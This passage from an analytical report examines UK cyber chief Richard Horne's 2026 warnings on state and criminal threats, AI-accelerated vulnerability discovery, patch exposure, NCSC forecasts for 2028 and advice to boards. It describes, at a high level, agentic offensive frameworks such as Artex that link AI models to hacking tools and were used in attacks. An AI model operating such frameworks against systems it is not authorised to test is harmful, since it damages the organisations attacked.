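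Six months later, at CYBERUK, Horne said most of the nationally significant incidents his teams were handling came directly or indirectly from states. He called China a "peer competitor in cyberspace" and said Russia was using techniques from its war in Ukraine against other countries it considered hostile. But he said ransomware and other crime remained the most common threat to organisations.

Horne and the RUSI commentator could both be right, because Horne was counting serious incidents and the commentator was judging disruption. A state can spy on an important network for months without causing the disruption of a ransomware attack, which can stop a factory overnight. The balance may also have changed between October and April. The NCSC's caseload is not typical of what companies face. The NCSC called ransomware the most pervasive threat to UK organisations in 2024, but only 20 of the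 430 incidents it handled that year involved ransomware. A board that judged its likely attackers from the NCSC's most serious cases would probably worry too much about states and too little about criminals.

Martin Riley, chief technology officer of the private company Bridewell, said in April 2026 that his firm was not seeing Russian state hackers directly target British infrastructure in large numbers. He expected more attacks from Iran. This does not refute Horne, because Bridewell sees only part of the country's networks and lacks GCHQ's intelligence, and Horne's figures also cover other states and the suppliers to infrastructure.

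Horne gave another reason for companies to prepare for attacks by states. He said at CYBERUK that if the UK were in or near a conflict, it would probably face large-scale attacks by hacktivists, who attack for political reasons. These attacks could be as disruptive as ransomware, but victims could not pay to get their systems back. The Irish health service refused to pay its attackers but still relied on a decryption key from them. A company whose recovery plan depends on getting a key would be in serious trouble if the attackers had no interest in providing one.

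By November 2026 many politicians shared Horne's concern. *Government slammed for 'complacent' cyber resilience stance* (Kelly, 2026) reports a survey by the security company NCC Group in which 51% of MPs said the UK was failing to keep pace with cyber threats and 47% thought it was unprepared for a major attack on critical infrastructure. A House of Lords committee had also criticised the government's preparations. It is hard to know how much Horne contributed to this concern. The survey came out after hackers had spoiled food at European supermarket chains by tampering with refrigeration systems, which may have alarmed MPs more than any speech did.

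## Horne's warnings about AI and cyber attacks

### The argument

When Horne launched the NCSC's 2026 Annual Review on 3 November, he warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents in the coming months. Martin reported him as saying that the danger was growing because attackers could now find and exploit, on an enormous scale, vulnerabilities that organisations had tolerated for too long, and "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". In April he had described the combination of rapid technological change and geopolitical tension as a "perfect storm", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances*.

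Horne's argument starts with old technology. He said organisations had for decades "got away with doing tech on the cheap", keeping systems in use after their makers stopped supporting them and delaying upgrades to save money. Engineers call the resulting backlog technical debt. Organisations got away with it because a flaw in an obscure old system did little harm while nobody had the time to look for it.

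AI greatly reduces the work of searching software for vulnerabilities. A skilled researcher might need weeks to examine one program, whereas AI models can read large amounts of code and test the suspicious parts automatically. As evidence, Horne said that major technology providers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in October alone.

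These figures don't measure the danger directly. One month's total does not show how fast the number is rising. Linux developers also count almost any bug that might affect security as a vulnerability, so a total of a thousand patches can overstate the number of usable ways into a computer.

This work helps defenders because suppliers can fix flaws before criminals find them. But attackers can compare the software before and after an update to work out what the supplier fixed, then attack anyone who has not installed the update. In May 2025 the NCSC warned that the time between the disclosure of a vulnerability and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly reduce it further.

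Suppose a company takes 30 days to install a patch, and attackers need 25 days to turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack. The company is exposed for five days per flaw. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the exposure rises to 28 days per flaw. If suppliers also start fixing 50 flaws a month in the company's software instead of 10, the exposure added up across a month's flaws rises from 50 days to 1,400, even though the company installs each patch as quickly as before.

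Patching faster is difficult because companies have to test updates first, in case a faulty one causes an outage. The NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) therefore advised preparing before the updates arrived. Legacy technology that no longer receives patches stays exposed until its owner replaces it or disconnects it from the network.

The argument is weaker for flaws that attackers discover first, because no patch exists yet and companies that patch quickly are as exposed as those that patch slowly. Horne acknowledged this kind of attack when he told the BBC in December that underinvestment had left society vulnerable to hackers who were using AI to uncover previously unknown flaws (Ingham, 2026, *NCSC head warns AI is exposing years of underinvestment in technology*). Newer systems may contain fewer such flaws, but companies would also need to detect and contain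 break-ins, as he advised in 2013.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Horne also said AI could be "one of the greatest opportunities in cyber defence". The government has begun using the most advanced AI systems to look for weaknesses in its own networks. One project, DROMOS, began as a four-week pilot. Officials then extended it to live government systems, where it found hundreds of potential security issues, some critical. This is good evidence that the method works, but the benefit depends on how many of the issues departments fix.

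The NCSC plans two larger projects. A £70 million National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre will use AI to look for vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. The government has allotted £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents (programs that can carry out a series of steps with little supervision). The NCSC will supply the platform and threat intelligence, while security companies and open-source developers will build agents to detect and block attacks inside organisations.

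In the Annual Review, the NCSC said it expected defenders to keep the "structural advantage". They own the systems, so they can monitor and change them and decide what counts as normal behaviour. But the NCSC said defenders would need investment and discipline to realise this advantage.

David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, was less optimistic about the near future, warning that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders at first because autonomous defences were not yet mature enough to rely on (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

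Both views can be right. Attackers can use an unreliable tool, since a criminal whose agent fails against nine companies can try a tenth. A hospital can tolerate less error, because a defensive agent might disconnect a working system by mistake. In the longer term, defenders' control of their own networks could outweigh this advantage. However, many organisations have ignored the NCSC's basic advice for years, so it would be optimistic to assume that most of them will adopt AI defences with the necessary discipline.

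### The two forecasts for 2028

In June 2026, at the time of Horne's RUSI lecture, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that by 2028 attackers would use AI tools to exploit known weaknesses in ageing technology across critical national infrastructure, according to The Record.

In November it judged that attackers were "highly likely" to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028. It also expected China and Russia to be using AI routinely in their cyber operations by then.

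In UK intelligence assessments, "highly likely" means a probability of roughly 80% to 90%, "likely" means about 55% to 75%, and "almost certain" means 95% or more. These ranges come from a standard scale, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment's probability yardstick. The NCSC included a set of likelihood ranges in its January 2024 assessment of AI and cyber threats.

Reports of the 2028 forecasts have not always followed this scale. RUSI wrote that attackers "will likely" use AI in the way the June forecast described, and ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) summarised the November forecast as "likely". On the yardstick, "likely" means a considerably lower probability than the NCSC gave. The NCSC overstated the probability in its own November headline, which had the UK "facing" AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure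 within two years, although it saw a 10% to 20% chance of the forecast attack not happening.

Either forecast could come true without the other. If an AI agent found an unpatched server at a water company and a spy used it to copy files, this would fit the June forecast but involve no ransomware. If criminals tricked an employee into opening AI-powered ransomware on a modern, fully updated computer, this would fit the November forecast even though they exploited no ageing technology.

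The November forecast also sets a fairly low bar, because one attack on one operator would fulfil it, even if the operator recovered within a day. It therefore gives a board little idea of how much damage to expect. The term "AI-powered malware" is also unclear. Malware that uses an AI model while it is running would clearly count, but it is less clear whether ordinary ransomware written with a chatbot's help would. Investigators may not be able to tell whether a criminal had such help.

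An earlier NCSC forecast has held up well. In a 2025 assessment of the period to 2027, published during Horne's first year, the NCSC judged it highly likely (a probability of 80% to 90%) that the spread of AI tools would give a wider range of state and non-state attackers access to AI-enabled methods of breaking in. By November 2026 it was describing attackers who used such methods with cheap, widely available tools. The NCSC was assessing its own prediction, and one correct forecast is little evidence that the probability was right, but it had not exaggerated how quickly the tools would spread.

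### The attacks of autumn 2026

In early November, the evidence for Horne's warning was incomplete. Suppliers were finding and fixing many more flaws, which officials took as a sign that AI was already transforming cyber security, but experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Finding a flaw is only the first step in an attack, and defenders may have been getting most of the benefit.

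Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Its statement, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), concerned "agentic offensive frameworks", which connect an AI model to ordinary hacking tools. The model chooses a tool, reads the result and decides what to try next, and it can repeat this for hours. Developers originally built these frameworks for red teaming, the kind of simulated attack that PwC sold to its clients.

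According to Martin, the NCSC said the frameworks worked faster than human attackers without such tools, searched more thoroughly, learned instantly from failure and cost little to run. Attackers were combining them with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The most prominent framework was Artex, which attackers reportedly used against the European Commission in October. Faisal (2026) reported in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold inside a network. The frameworks were easy to detect because they generated a lot of suspicious activity, but the NCSC warned that future versions might be stealthier.

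The statement supports Horne's main point. The NCSC said none of the weaknesses were new, and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. Its examples included a forgotten key, a credential that gives access to a system. Such a key might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an agent could now find it in minutes.

The statement is weaker evidence for the rise in incidents that Horne had predicted. The NCSC did not quantify the "marked rise", and an increase in AI-assisted attacks need not mean an equal increase in attacks overall, since some criminals may simply have switched to AI tools. The statement also does not show that attackers were exploiting the thousands of flaws that suppliers had recently patched, and a supplier's patch does not secure a key that a company has left exposed.

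The rise began in September, about two months before Horne's speech, so the speech did not predict it. Victims' reports may have reached the NCSC too late for the Review, or officials may have meant only that exploitation had not risen as fast as the number of patches. A better test would be whether total incidents rise in the following year, and how many begin with a flaw the victim could already have patched.

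A cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays most state benefits, left some of its services offline. In early December the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said the attack had been "AI-enabled", according to Ingham. The attack shows that the threat reaches central government, but "AI-enabled" could describe anything from a phishing email written by a chatbot to a break-in carried out by an AI agent on its own.

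The NCSC used stronger language that month. In its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh argued that the progress of frontier models had changed the risk for every organisation. This does not contradict Horne's claim that AI had not created new kinds of attack. The Annual Review itself predicted large changes in how attackers work. In the Review's chapter *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency thought AI unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally, but highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient and let them work on a larger scale.

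### What Horne asks of boards and the public

In his December interview with the BBC, Horne said any large organisation without a technology renewal programme reporting to its board should have one "by Monday lunch". He described the country's technology as layers added without the investment to keep them current, which made it complex and hard to secure. In his November speech he had warned executives that they might have to explain to shareholders, employees and customers why "food isn't on shelves" or "lights aren't on".

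The deadline was for having a programme, since no large organisation could replace its old systems over a weekend. The request is still more useful than a general appeal to take cyber security seriously, because a director can ask whether the programme exists, which systems it covers and when each will be replaced. But reporting to the board is not enough by itself. A board committee at the Irish health service had discussed cyber risk before the 2021 attack, to little effect.

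Replacing systems can also take longer than the two years in the NCSC's forecasts. A board would have to decide what to do first, and could sensibly start with internet-facing systems that no longer receive patches. It could isolate any that it cannot replace quickly.

Horne asked much less of the public, advising people to keep their phones up to date, back up their data and use two-step verification, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. Ingham reported that Horne expected a "bumpy" time with some incidents but thought the country could get through it.

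Horne was also more reassuring about banks than the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had suggested that people could consider having more than one bank account in case of disruption. Horne said he did not have a second bank, because he had worked in the industry and knew how much attention it gave to security. His experience is relevant, but he left Barclays in 2013, and even a well-defended bank can suffer an outage. Narayan's suggestion is reasonable even if Horne is right that people's savings are safe, because a second account would let a customer buy food if the first bank's systems failed for a day.

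That week there was also a public debate about testing AI models. Blaise Metreweli, the chief of MI6, asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to open their models to independent testing before release (Lin, 2026, *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*). The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls to make such testing a legal requirement. He argued that Britain could lose access to overseas technology if it regulated alone (Business Quarter, 2026, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*), and said it was "not as easy" as passing a law (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). His position is compatible with Metreweli's request if developers agree to testing voluntarily.

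Horne does not appear to have taken a public position on mandatory testing. His advice to replace old systems and install patches would apply whether or not the law required testing.
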